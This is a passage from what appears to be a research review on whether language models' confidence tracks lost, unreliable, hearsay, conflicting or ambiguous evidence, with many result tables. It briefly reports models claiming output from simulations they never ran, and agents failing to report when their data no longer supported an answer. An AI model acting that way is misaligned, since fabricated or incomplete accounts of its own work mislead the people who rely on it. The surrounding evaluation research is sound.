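Average confidence fell, but individual sequences were erratic. The model became more confident after losing more of the object in 43.6% of steps, and 92% of sequences contained at least one such step. The second figure adds little to the first, because with four steps per sequence, a 43.6% rate would produce at least one such step in about 90% of sequences if the steps were independent.

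The 43.6% also needs care, because a rise of a tenth of a point counts the same as a rise of 30 points. When the patch covered an irrelevant area, the wrong-way rate was 52.8%, about what random variation around a flat line would give. The model also answered again at every step, so some of the rises may be differences between its confidence in one answer and its confidence in another.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A vision model's stated confidence dipped as the researchers hid more of its own written reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it. They left the evidence in place, though.

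Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, degraded medical images in 14 steps of noise or blur, ending with a black image. They tested MedGemma, a Google medical model, on cases it had answered correctly and with high probability when the image was clean. Each question included an option to abstain. They defined a breaking point as the first step at which confident, correct answers were no more common than they would be under constant guessing.

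At the breaking point, the model still chose an answer in between 16% of cases, for blurred photographs of the retina, and 100%, for skin lesions. For yes/no questions about radiology images, it answered 84% of cases with noise and 87% with blur. Answering at this point is not always a mistake, since the model still got 67% of the noisy radiology cases right. But it got about 64% of the skin lesion cases wrong.

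At the last step with the retina photographs, where the images were black, MedGemma's abstentions depended on the position of the abstention option. The model abstained on all 256 images, the ideal behaviour, when the option was last on the list, but on none when the researchers moved it to the beginning or the middle. Moving an option is a control change, and here it had a larger effect than almost any loss of information in the experiment.

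### When confidence should stay high

A model's confidence can reasonably stay high after it loses information. It may have memorised the answer, as in Van Buuren's examples, or the missing part may not have mattered, as when Muhamath's patches cover irrelevant areas. Either could be true of Kim and colleagues' incomplete texts, which drop about half the sentences.

This objection defeats any test that compares confidence with the amount removed, such as the share of frames or sentences. It doesn't defeat a comparison with the model's own accuracy. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, built a test on that comparison. They gave models the same question with different subsets of the evidence and sampled ten answers for each subset to estimate the chance of success. Between any two subsets, confidence should change by as much as the success rate does:

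*c*₂ − *c*₁ ≈ *p*₂ − *p*₁

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is its success rate. If the model doesn't need the removed information to answer, *p* stays high and so should *c*.

The researchers also prove that the average squared error of confidence splits into two parts. One is the error in a model's average confidence on each question, and the other is the error in how its confidence varies between versions of the question. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time with a document and 10% without it, and gives 50% confidence both times. Its average confidence matches its average success rate, so the first part is zero. The second part is 0.16, and the model can reduce it only by changing its confidence when the document is missing.

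Li and colleagues tested this on emergency hospital records, medical exam questions and questions that need facts from three separate paragraphs. They asked models to state their probability of answering correctly from the available information. They also measured the internal probability that the model assigned to answering now instead of seeking more information. The table shows the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success, where 1 would be perfect.

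| Model and measure | Hospital records | Exam questions | Three-paragraph questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, stated | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.6, internal | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2.6, internal after training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, internal | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, internal after training | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

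Stated confidence tended to move in the right direction, since all its correlations are positive, but the link was weak. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the correlation was as low as 0.10 on the hospital records. Some of the weakness comes from noise, because ten samples give only a rough success rate and no method could reach a correlation of 1. Noise can't fully explain the weak link on the three-paragraph questions, because when the researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict its success rate on them, its internal measure reached 0.72 against the same noisy figures.

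The errors followed a pattern in which internal confidence before training rose with each relevant paragraph, whether or not that paragraph made the question answerable. In some of the three-paragraph questions, each fact led to the next, and the question couldn't be answered without the last one. Li and colleagues replaced missing paragraphs with unhelpful ones to keep the number of paragraphs constant. With the first two useful paragraphs but not the third, the success rate was 6%, but internal confidence before training was 71%.

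The same thing happened in a case of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder in newborns. Qwen3.5-9B named the disease in 2 of 10 attempts from the baby's history, in 4 of 10 when an X-ray was added, and in all 10 when a biopsy was added too. Its internal confidence before training was 96%, 99% and 100%. The objection about prior knowledge doesn't apply here, because the model did not know the answer from the history alone.

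Correct answers after a loss of information can also be misleading. In Hao and Floresca's noise experiment, the model kept giving the right answer in 37 of the 128 radiology cases all the way to the black image. In 34 of those, the right answer was "No", which was also the model's usual reply to a black image. On clean images, its usual answer switched from "No" to "Yes" when the order of the options was reversed. High accuracy on questions like these may reflect a default answer that happens to be right, so the tester should balance the right answers and vary the order of the options.

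### Whether the measures agree

Most of the measures indicate lower confidence when information is removed. Stated confidence fell in the video test, token probability fell in the masking test, agreement fell with shorter passages, and GPT 5.2 deferred more when more facts were missing. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information also lowered stated confidence, by about 4.8 points on average.

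Different measures of confidence show different amounts of response, even when the model and the questions are the same. Qwen3-4B's confidence responded well when expressed in words and hardly at all when expressed in numbers. In the video test, stated confidence followed accuracy better than option probability did. In Li and colleagues' test, the internal measure had the higher correlation in eight of nine comparisons across Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B.

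Kumaran also found that internal probabilities, once calibrated, tracked correctness more closely than stated confidence did, and concludes that the two are not interchangeable. That finding is about how well each measure separates right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't settle which measure responds better to lost information. The evidence so far suggests that that depends on the model and the exact request, so a tester who wants to know about stated confidence has to measure it directly.

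Abstention is the hardest measure to interpret, because it can change with an instruction or the position of an option while the information stays the same. But it is often the behaviour that matters to a user, and it is the main measure in tests of the newest models.

### Models of late 2026

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models. The agents wrote and ran code to answer 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. For each question, the researchers made a version of the data files without the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question. They also made a control version with the cells and genes in a different order. The Claude agents kept the same answer in 98% of the control runs, just as often as when they repeated the original task.

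Each agent had to report whether the data supported its answer. After the evidence was removed, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the question could not be answered from the data, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

The objection about prior knowledge is strong here because the Claude agents answered 83% of the questions correctly with no data. It was therefore often reasonable for them to keep their answer, but unreasonable not to report that the data no longer supported it. When the researchers replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, accuracy without data on those questions fell from 87% to 27%. After losing the evidence, the agents still earned 52% of the credit for the original answer with the codes,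 down from 79% with the real names. Agents can reach the right option by ruling out the others, which *When Confidence Fails* (2026) prevents in clinical questions by removing the right option.

Zhang and Li also added the option "the provided data are insufficient". The option more than halved the credit for the original answer when the evidence was missing, and it did not change accuracy on the intact data. As with the benefit claims, the models detected more gaps than their answers showed when the format pushed them to choose.

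*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of agents that trace changes in land use from satellite images, allows "insufficient evidence" as an answer to every question. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the images, and each model tried them three times. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in all 36 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, and the older Gemini 3 Flash in 5. These questions have no matched answerable versions, so the test's other questions have to serve as the comparison. On those, Opus 5.5 abstained in about 4% of the runs that asked it to recognise something in the images and in none of the runs that asked for a calculation, so it was clearly separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

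GPT-6 Astra was much more cautious than GPT-6 Sol. On recognition questions that needed a map, Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98% of the rest. Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 78% of the rest. In 100 such runs, Astra would give about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one, and Sol about 72 right and 20 wrong. Astra's caution gives the better overall result if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

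## Changing the reliability and agreement of evidence

A tester can change how trustworthy a text is without changing how much the model has to read. For example, the tester might attribute the Tarnfield handbook's line about annual leave to a colleague's memory instead, or make another page contradict it.

Kim and colleagues tried several changes of this kind on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two now outdated OpenAI models. They presented each question with no supporting text, with the good text from the original dataset, or with an altered text. The table gives average stated confidence and accuracy on science questions.

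| Supporting text | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Good text | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Good text plus half as many false sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Half of the good text | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
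| Every sentence false | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Text for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Adding false sentences to the good text did not change GPT-3.5's confidence, which was 95% even when the researchers appended a false version of every sentence. The model's accuracy did not fall either, so it could evidently identify the true half, perhaps from its own knowledge or because the true sentences came first. Judged by its accuracy, it was right to stay as confident as before, whereas a reader who knew nothing about the subject could not have told which half to believe and should have become much less sure.

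GPT-3.5's confidence fell by almost 14 points when it was given text for a different question, which should have had no effect. Text full of false statements lowered it much less. Accuracy also fell by 14 points, as it had on the trivia questions, so the irrelevant text distracted the model, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy. The distraction seems to depend on the topic. When the irrelevant text consisted of solutions to arithmetic problems, confidence and accuracy were both closer to their levels with no text.

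A drop in confidence is harder to justify for Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model. An irrelevant text cut its confidence on science questions from 93% to 55%, while its accuracy hardly changed (65% and 66%). The wording of the request may partly explain the drop. The model was asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence", and taken literally, this could justify a low answer because the given evidence didn't support the guess.

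### Misleading text

False text did the most damage on school arithmetic problems. The models had to reply with only a guess and a probability, so they couldn't write out any working. With no supporting text, GPT-3.5 got 8% of these problems right and gave 74% confidence. With a worked solution in which every sentence was false, it got 2% right and its confidence rose to 93%.

The researchers also falsified the solutions gradually.

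| Share of sentences that are false | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8% | 95.1% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| 30% | 96.1% | 77.2% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 95.6% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 64.0% |
| 80% | 94.9% | 26.7% | 85.2% | 27.0% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 2.3% | 88.2% | 16.5% |

GPT-4o's confidence dropped by 12 points when 30% of the sentences were false, then stayed roughly level while its accuracy fell by another 63 points. GPT-3.5's confidence barely changed. Accuracy is an unfair standard for judging confidence when a reader can't detect a planted falsehood, but it is fair for arithmetic, because anyone can check the steps. These models had no room to check them, so the result is more a warning about quick answers than a measure of what the models could have worked out.

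Across the three sets of questions and two models, completely false text lowered confidence by two to five points in five of the six cases. In the sixth, GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, it raised confidence by 19 points. This rise cancelled out the falls, so mean confidence did not change, and the significance test gave a p-value of 0.99.

### The same answer from a better or worse source

When a text contained the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory, GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 83.5%, compared with 94.3% when the text gave good reason to believe the answer. The average probability it assigned to the words of its answer was nearly the same in both cases, at 78.5% and 78.1%.

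Kim and colleagues also varied the strength of the evidence directly. In one pair of texts, the first attributed the answer to an authoritative source and the second to somebody like an anonymous poster. Other pairs contrasted detailed with vague evidence, recent with old findings, and controlled experiments with eyewitness accounts. Both GPT models stated higher confidence for the stronger text in every comparison. Across all comparisons, the difference was statistically significant for stated confidence and answer agreement, but not for token probability.

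The clearest figures on source credibility come from Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Measure | Authoritative source | Anonymous source |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 98.1% | 82.2% |
| Token probability | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| Answer agreement | 97.4% | 98.6% |
| Accuracy (stated confidence runs) | 86.5% | 85.5% |

Only stated confidence responded to who was speaking. The other two measures reflect how readily the model produces an answer, and both texts contain the answer. So although some of the missing-information tests support preferring internal measures, that preference doesn't carry over to this kind of change.

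We can't use accuracy to judge whether a 16-point drop in confidence was the right size. Accuracy hardly changed because the testers put the right answer in both texts, and the model had no way to detect this. Also, no one specified how often anonymous posts are right, so the test can only show whether confidence moved in the right direction.

### Learned or merely heard

GPT-4o wrote those pairs of texts, so they may differ in more than the source. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, kept the new information the same and changed only the phrase introducing it. Each item has a one-line description of a scene, a statement that may be true of it, and an extra sentence that makes the statement more or less likely. The model reads the extra sentence after either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", then gives the probability that the statement is true. In a separate conversation,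 it gives the probability without the extra sentence.

The experiment tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, on 120 or 240 scenes. Each scene had one strengthening and one weakening sentence. The configurations included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as well as open models with as few as four billion parameters. The score is the average movement in the expected direction, which equals half the gap between the probability after the strengthening sentence and the probability after the weakening one. A wording that raised or lowered every probability equally would therefore not affect the score.

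When the model had "learned" the sentence, its confidence moved in the right direction on average in all 15 configurations, by 16 to 29 points. When "someone said" the sentence, confidence moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of them. The exceptions were GPT-oss-120B, where the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and Qwen3.5-4B, where confidence moved very slightly more.

| Model | Movement, learned | Movement, hearsay | Wrong-way rate, learned | Wrong-way rate, hearsay |
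|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 19.9 points | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |

If the speaker knows what they are talking about with probability *r*, and the remark is otherwise uninformative, confidence after hearsay is a weighted average of confidence with the fact and confidence without it, as it was when Ann might have been looking at a different object. Hearsay therefore moves confidence *r* times as far as the fact itself would. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 19.9 points after hearsay, compared with 25.3 for the fact itself, which implies an *r* of 79%. The implied *r* for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is 86%.

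A stranger's remark about an everyday scene might deserve that much trust, or much less. Jhang does not say which, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. Nobody collected probabilities from people for the same items, and the scenes have no exact answer, so there is no expected movement to divide by when calculating a response ratio. For the same reason, any of the movements of 16 to 29 points could be too small or too large.

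GPT-6.1 Sol also discounted weakening sentences more than strengthening ones. A weakening sentence lowered its confidence by 24.7 points when learned and 16.5 when heard, a third less. A strengthening sentence raised it by 25.9 points when learned and 23.3 when heard, a tenth less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar imbalance, but in OLMo-2 nearly all the discount was on strengthening sentences. A bigger discount for weakening sentences could be sensible, because they tend to go against what the scene suggests, and an unlikely claim from a stranger is more likely to be wrong. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

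It didn't test other wordings either. "Here is something else you learned" implies that the information is true, and "Someone said that" was the only form of hearsay. Rewording each introduction as a control would show how much of the discount is due to those particular phrases.

### Movements in the wrong direction

Doubt about a speaker should make a model's confidence move less, but not in the opposite direction. Yet with hearsay, confidence moved the wrong way more often in all six models in the table, and in Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. Jhang therefore describes the effect as changing the direction of the movement as well as reducing its size.

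Some of the increase could be due to chance, because random variation can reverse a small change more easily than a large one. When GPT-6.1 Sol was asked the same question twice, its figure changed by 2.3 points on average. The average change was 8 to 10 points for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 77% of the changes in the wrong direction for learned sentences were 10 points or less.

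The labels also cause some apparent errors, so even an ideal reader would have a wrong-way rate above zero here. In the dataset's own human check, people judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening ones. On a few items, 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved the "wrong" way, which suggests a problem with those items.

Neither explanation covers the most extreme cases. One scene showed two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence said the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, began at 80% confidence. Its confidence fell to 0% when the age was presented as something the model had learned, and rose to 100% when it was presented as something someone had said. Jhang suggests that the model dismissed the remark as incompatible with college football. But dismissing the remark should return confidence to 80%, and nothing in it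 justifies the extra 20 points.

One possible reason is that in ordinary conversation, "someone said" can hint that the speaker doesn't believe the claim. Another is that the model shifts from reasoning about the scene to reasoning about why somebody would make the claim. Both are guesses for now.

### Five estimates instead of one

Saturation affected this experiment too. When asked for a single probability, GPT-6.1 Sol gave an answer of at most 5% or at least 95% in a quarter of cases, and OLMo-2 did so in 42%.

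Jhang also asked for five estimates of the same probability, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. On one item, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 15%, 20%, 12%, 25% and 8%, with weights of 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, which average to about 17%. This method made extreme figures rarer in every configuration, but it often had drawbacks.

| Model | Extreme figures, one estimate | Extreme figures, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
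|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |

The two small models lost about half or more of their movement in confidence. With one estimate, Qwen3-8B's confidence did not change after 23% of the strengthening sentences. With five estimates, it did not change after 5% of them, but it moved the wrong way after 34%, up from 14%. Over both kinds of sentence, confidence moved the right way 66% of the time with either method.

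Averaging accounts for some of the loss, because unlikely alternatives dilute the main estimate. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the highest weight moved further than the weighted average, which in turn moved further than a plain average. For Qwen3-8B, using only the top estimate recovered about 3 of the 8 lost points. For OLMo-2 it recovered none, so the model's estimates had stopped tracking the evidence. Testers who switch formats to avoid saturation therefore need to check that the model still responds to the evidence.

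Unlike a single figure, the five estimates give a measure of how sure the model is of its own estimate. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates had a typical spread of 9.2 points before the extra sentence. The spread narrowed by 1.6 points when the model learned the sentence as a fact, and was 0.7 points wider when the same sentence was hearsay than when it was a learned fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the same pattern, but Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2 did not. A model honestly expressing doubt about a source would show this pattern. The changes are small, though, and Jhang looked for them only after seeing the main results.

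### A text against a picture

When two sources contradict each other, a model should give more weight to the more reliable one. Barua and colleagues tested this on small open vision-language models, which take both text and images. Each question came with a passage and a picture that supported different answers, such as a description of a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. They made a grid of 36 versions by blurring the picture and replacing words in the passage with random ones.

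They measured each model's preference between the two answers, in log-odds, from the probabilities it gave to the words of each answer, rather than asking it to state its confidence. When the models reasoned about the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions, their choice matched this preference 75% to 82% of the time, excluding cases where the choice changed with the order of the options.

A simple additive rule predicted the preferences well:

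preference = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (picture weight × picture evidence)

The prior is the model's preference when it sees only the question. The text evidence is the shift in log-odds from the prior when the model also sees the passage but not the picture, and the picture evidence is the shift when it sees the picture but not the passage. Positive values favour the text's answer, and negative values favour the picture's. A reader who follows Bayes' rule and treats the sources as independent gives the text and picture evidence a weight of 1 each.

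The researchers estimated the weights from the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged, then used them to predict preferences in the other 25 versions on new questions. The rule explained 69% (Gemma 3) to 86% (GLM-4.6V) of the variation in preference, measured by R². With both weights fixed at 1, it explained 48% to 72%. A rival rule, in which the model follows whichever source is stronger, explained only 45% to 61%, so these models appear to blend the two sources.

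The fitted weights ranged from 0.43 to 0.86 for text and from 0.59 to 0.93 for pictures. They work like response ratios, so weights below 1 mean that evidence moved the models less in combination than it did alone. Measurement noise may explain some of this shortfall, because it pulls such estimates towards zero. When the researchers fitted the averages for each version of the grid instead of individual questions, most of the weights were closer to 1. But the text weights for Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V stayed between about 0.5 and 0.75, so these two models seem to underweight text when a picture contradicts it.

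On undamaged photographs of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 gives the picture more weight than the text but still usually chooses the text's answer, which fits earlier work that described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". This happens because a passage that states the answer outright is much stronger evidence than a picture the model has to interpret. On average, the text evidence was 4.77, the picture evidence −1.65 and the prior −0.10. With weights of 0.48 for the text and 0.71 for the picture, the preference comes to about 1.0, which is a 73% chance of choosing the text's answer. With both weights at 1, the chance would have been 95%.

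The researchers also blacked out parts of the pictures and rewrote the passages to give progressively less support, for example by describing a brand name on a pair of skis as "faintly" instead of "clearly" visible. The old weights predicted the new preferences about as well as newly fitted ones.

### Whether agreement comes from copying

The additive rule treats the passage and the picture as separate observations. The grid doesn't include a version where one draws on the other, and neither the hearsay experiment nor the evidence-types study varies whether one source copied another.

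The experiment with copied news reports varied the number of copies. In that experiment, two models ignored a note that three reports had a single origin. Jhang cites a related 2026 finding by Schuster and colleagues that models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media. The preference reversed once a low-credibility source's claim appeared several times.

Whether such a reversal is a mistake depends on where the repetitions came from. Three independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time add 2.54 to the log-odds, which outweighs the 2.20 from one witness who is right 90% of the time. If the second and third are only repeating the first, the three together add 0.85, and the better witness should outweigh them. A matched pair like the one where Ben either looked for himself or asked Ann would distinguish the two cases.

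### Comparing updates with Bayes' rule

Imran and colleagues judged models' updates against the models' own probabilities. Their main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between expected and actual changes in belief. They calculated it for five families of models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

Larger models were more coherent. Jhang reports a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters, so size accounted for about 82% of the variation between models. These models were not asked to state their confidence, so the trend may not hold for stated confidence.

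Filbry and colleagues used an exact outside reference. In each of their five invented worlds, a protein belongs to one of eight classes. The model gets a starting probability for each class, a full statistical description of the classes and experiments, and the results so far. It then states a new probability for every class. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the exact ones:

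divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the exact probability of a class, *q* is the probability the model gives it, and the sum is over all classes. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities all match the exact ones. If the exact probabilities are 70% and 30% and the model gives 95% and 5%, the divergence is 0.32. The divergence is largest when the model gives a near-zero probability to a class that is still possible.

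Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models in the main test drifted far from the exact answer after a few experiments. The newer ones often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, so they would have passed a test that checked only direction. The models also chose which experiment to run next. By the end, they gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability on average than an exact reasoner that chose its own experiments.

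Reasoning removed most of the error in the three models that could use it, however many results they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact reasoner throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. This changes how to read the evidence-types study, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had to reply with only a guess and a probability, and much newer models also fail under that condition.

The same researchers had models play twenty questions about animals. The reference came from each model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Reasoning helped there too, but less completely. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

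In a harder version of the protein test, no formula gives the exact probabilities, so finding them requires a computer simulation. Models recognised this, but when they could not run one, they sometimes reported output from simulations they had not run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could write and run code, it built a working simulation, and its probabilities came close to the reference.

Reasoning seems to help much less when the model isn't given the numbers. In the hearsay experiment, raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning effort from low to high increased its movement for learned sentences by only 1.7 points, and the discount for hearsay was 4.1 points at both settings.

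## Adding ambiguity, chance or further steps

A tester can keep the evidence the same and change the question, for example by making it vague, asking about a random draw, or adding a step to the calculation. These changes should usually lower the AI's confidence, but confidence should rise if the new question has several acceptable answers.

### One fact asked three ways

Goloburda and colleagues built their question triplets from 592 questions that each had a list of right answers. GPT-5 rewrote every question in three ways. For the clear version, the researchers picked one answer at random, and GPT-5 added enough detail to exclude the others. The version with several right answers asks for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the ambiguous version, GPT-5 removed a key detail from the clear question.

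People then checked all the versions, using web searches to confirm the answers to the clear ones. They dropped a triplet if any part of it couldn't be fixed, which left 539 triplets. The ambiguous versions needed the most work because GPT-5 tended to remove too much, leaving questions like "Who said that?", or too little. People edited 218 of the 592 ambiguous versions and rejected 26.

Making a question exactly as ambiguous as intended is hard. One example in the instructions to GPT-5 starts from a question whose answer is Juventus, the first club to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup. The ambiguous version replaces the tournaments' names with "all three of those tournaments in UEFA competition". Only a handful of clubs have won all three, so a reader who knows football could still guess Juventus with some confidence. A model may therefore be right to stay fairly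 confident on a question like this.

Three fairly small models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, got 65% to 69% of the clear questions right and 71% to 77% of those with several right answers. In 1,617 replies to ambiguous questions, they asked for clarification or declined to answer only 23 times, and Gemma 3 12B never did. But the instructions called for a short answer in one sentence and added "Provide only the answer", which discourages clarifying questions. The models rarely overrode these instructions when a question was unclear, but they may still have noticed the ambiguity.

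The models' confidence is better evidence of whether they detect ambiguity. The researchers scored 20 measures of confidence by discarding up to 75% of the answers, starting with the least confident, and checking how much better the remaining answers were. A score of 1 means the measure ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than discarding at random. For the last column of the table, they mixed clear and ambiguous questions and counted any direct answer to an ambiguous one as wrong, so a measure scores well if it gives ambiguous questions low confidence. The figures are for Qwen2.5-14B.

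| Measure | Clear questions | Several right answers | Clear and ambiguous mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Consistency of repeated samples | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Token entropy and consistency combined | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Stated confidence was the best of the 20 measures on the mixed questions but among the weaker ones when several answers were right. On the mixed questions, it ranked second for Gemma 3 12B but near the bottom for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, where the best measure combined token probabilities with the meaning of repeated samples. So stated confidence can reflect ambiguity that internal measures miss, though apparently not in the smallest model.

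One possible reason is that the model stated its confidence in a separate step, after being shown the question and its own answer. An ambiguous phrase like "that region" is easier to overlook when answering than when checking the answer. Repeated sampling doesn't include this check, so a model that uses the same reading every time gives the same answer and appears confident.

### Several right answers

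Repeated sampling errs in the opposite direction when a question has several right answers, as in the public holidays example. A model that considers *N* answers equally good gives each a probability of about 1/*N*, so its samples disagree even if it is confident that all *N* are right.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about headache pills. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement is a sensible 90%. When asked for any headache drug sold without a prescription, it again answers correctly in 18 of 20 samples, but 6 of these answers are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen. Agreement is now only 30% for acetaminophen and 60% for ibuprofen, although the model is as reliable as before.

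The 12,000 questions used to measure the effect each have exactly one, two, four or six right answers. Questions in the same subject area share a template, such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", where a wider range of years allows more right answers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Right answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence, given with the answer | Stated confidence, asked afterwards | Answer agreement |
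|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 94.8% | 63.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 94.7% | 60.9% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 93.1% | 56.1% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 92.3% | 54.4% | 35.9% |

Accuracy rose by almost 14 points, so confidence should have risen too, but answer agreement fell by 15 points. Stated confidence hardly changed when the model gave it along with the answer, and fell by 9 points when the researchers asked for it afterwards. None of the 15 measures they tested on this model was higher for questions with six right answers than for questions with one.

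The steepest fall, from 82% to 57%, came when the model listed several candidate answers with a confidence for each. That format divides one total among the candidates, which is unnecessary when several are right. If ibuprofen is an acceptable answer, that doesn't make acetaminophen any less likely to be one.

Agreement fell more for larger models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, it fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model has learned more of the right answers and alternates between them, so its greater knowledge lowers its confidence under this measure.

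Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only that of the most common one. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, this raised the AUROC slightly, from 75.3 for agreement to 76.7 (50 is chance), and it made almost no difference on questions with one right answer. The sum can also overstate the probability of being right. If a model gives a right and a wrong answer equally often to a question that has only one right answer, the two probabilities add up to 100%, but the model is right half the time.

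### Why the spread of answers cannot settle it

There is also a proof that no better formula could make measures of this kind work. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied questions with several valid answers, which they call ambiguous. They estimated how probability should be divided among the answers by counting how often each one appears with the question's subject in Wikipedia. For a question asking for one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the target was 35%, 36% and 29%. They defined the model's lack of knowledge as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the model's probabilities, which was also used to score the protein experiments.

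They then tested whether measures of uncertainty could rank questions by this distance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one right answer, and from 0.49 to 0.67 on two sets of questions with several valid answers. A measure that combined the predictions of three different models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on the trivia, but 0.50 or 0.51 on one of the new sets.

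A model might give heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each. If all three are equally common right answers, the model's distance from the truth is zero. If oxygen is the only right answer, the same prediction is off by ln 3, or 1.10. Nothing calculated from the prediction alone can therefore distinguish knowledge from ignorance. This problem disappears when there is only one right answer, because a prediction spread evenly over three options puts at most about a third on the right one.

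The proof covers measures based on a model's answer probabilities, including measures that combine several models. Tomov and colleagues also trained small networks to estimate uncertainty from a model's internal activity. These networks scored 0.56 to 0.65 on the two new sets, a failure that was found by experiment and does not follow from the proof. The team did not test stated confidence. The proof does not apply to it, because a model can take the question's wording into account when it states a figure.

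Their definition of knowledge is also stricter than most users need. A model that answers "oxygen" every time is always right about the fire triangle, even though its answers are far from matching the Wikipedia proportions. Someone who wants one correct component needs to know the probability that the answer given is acceptable. A tester can ask for that directly ("the probability that oxygen is one of the three components"), and the right figure then stays near 100% however many other answers there are.

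### Chance

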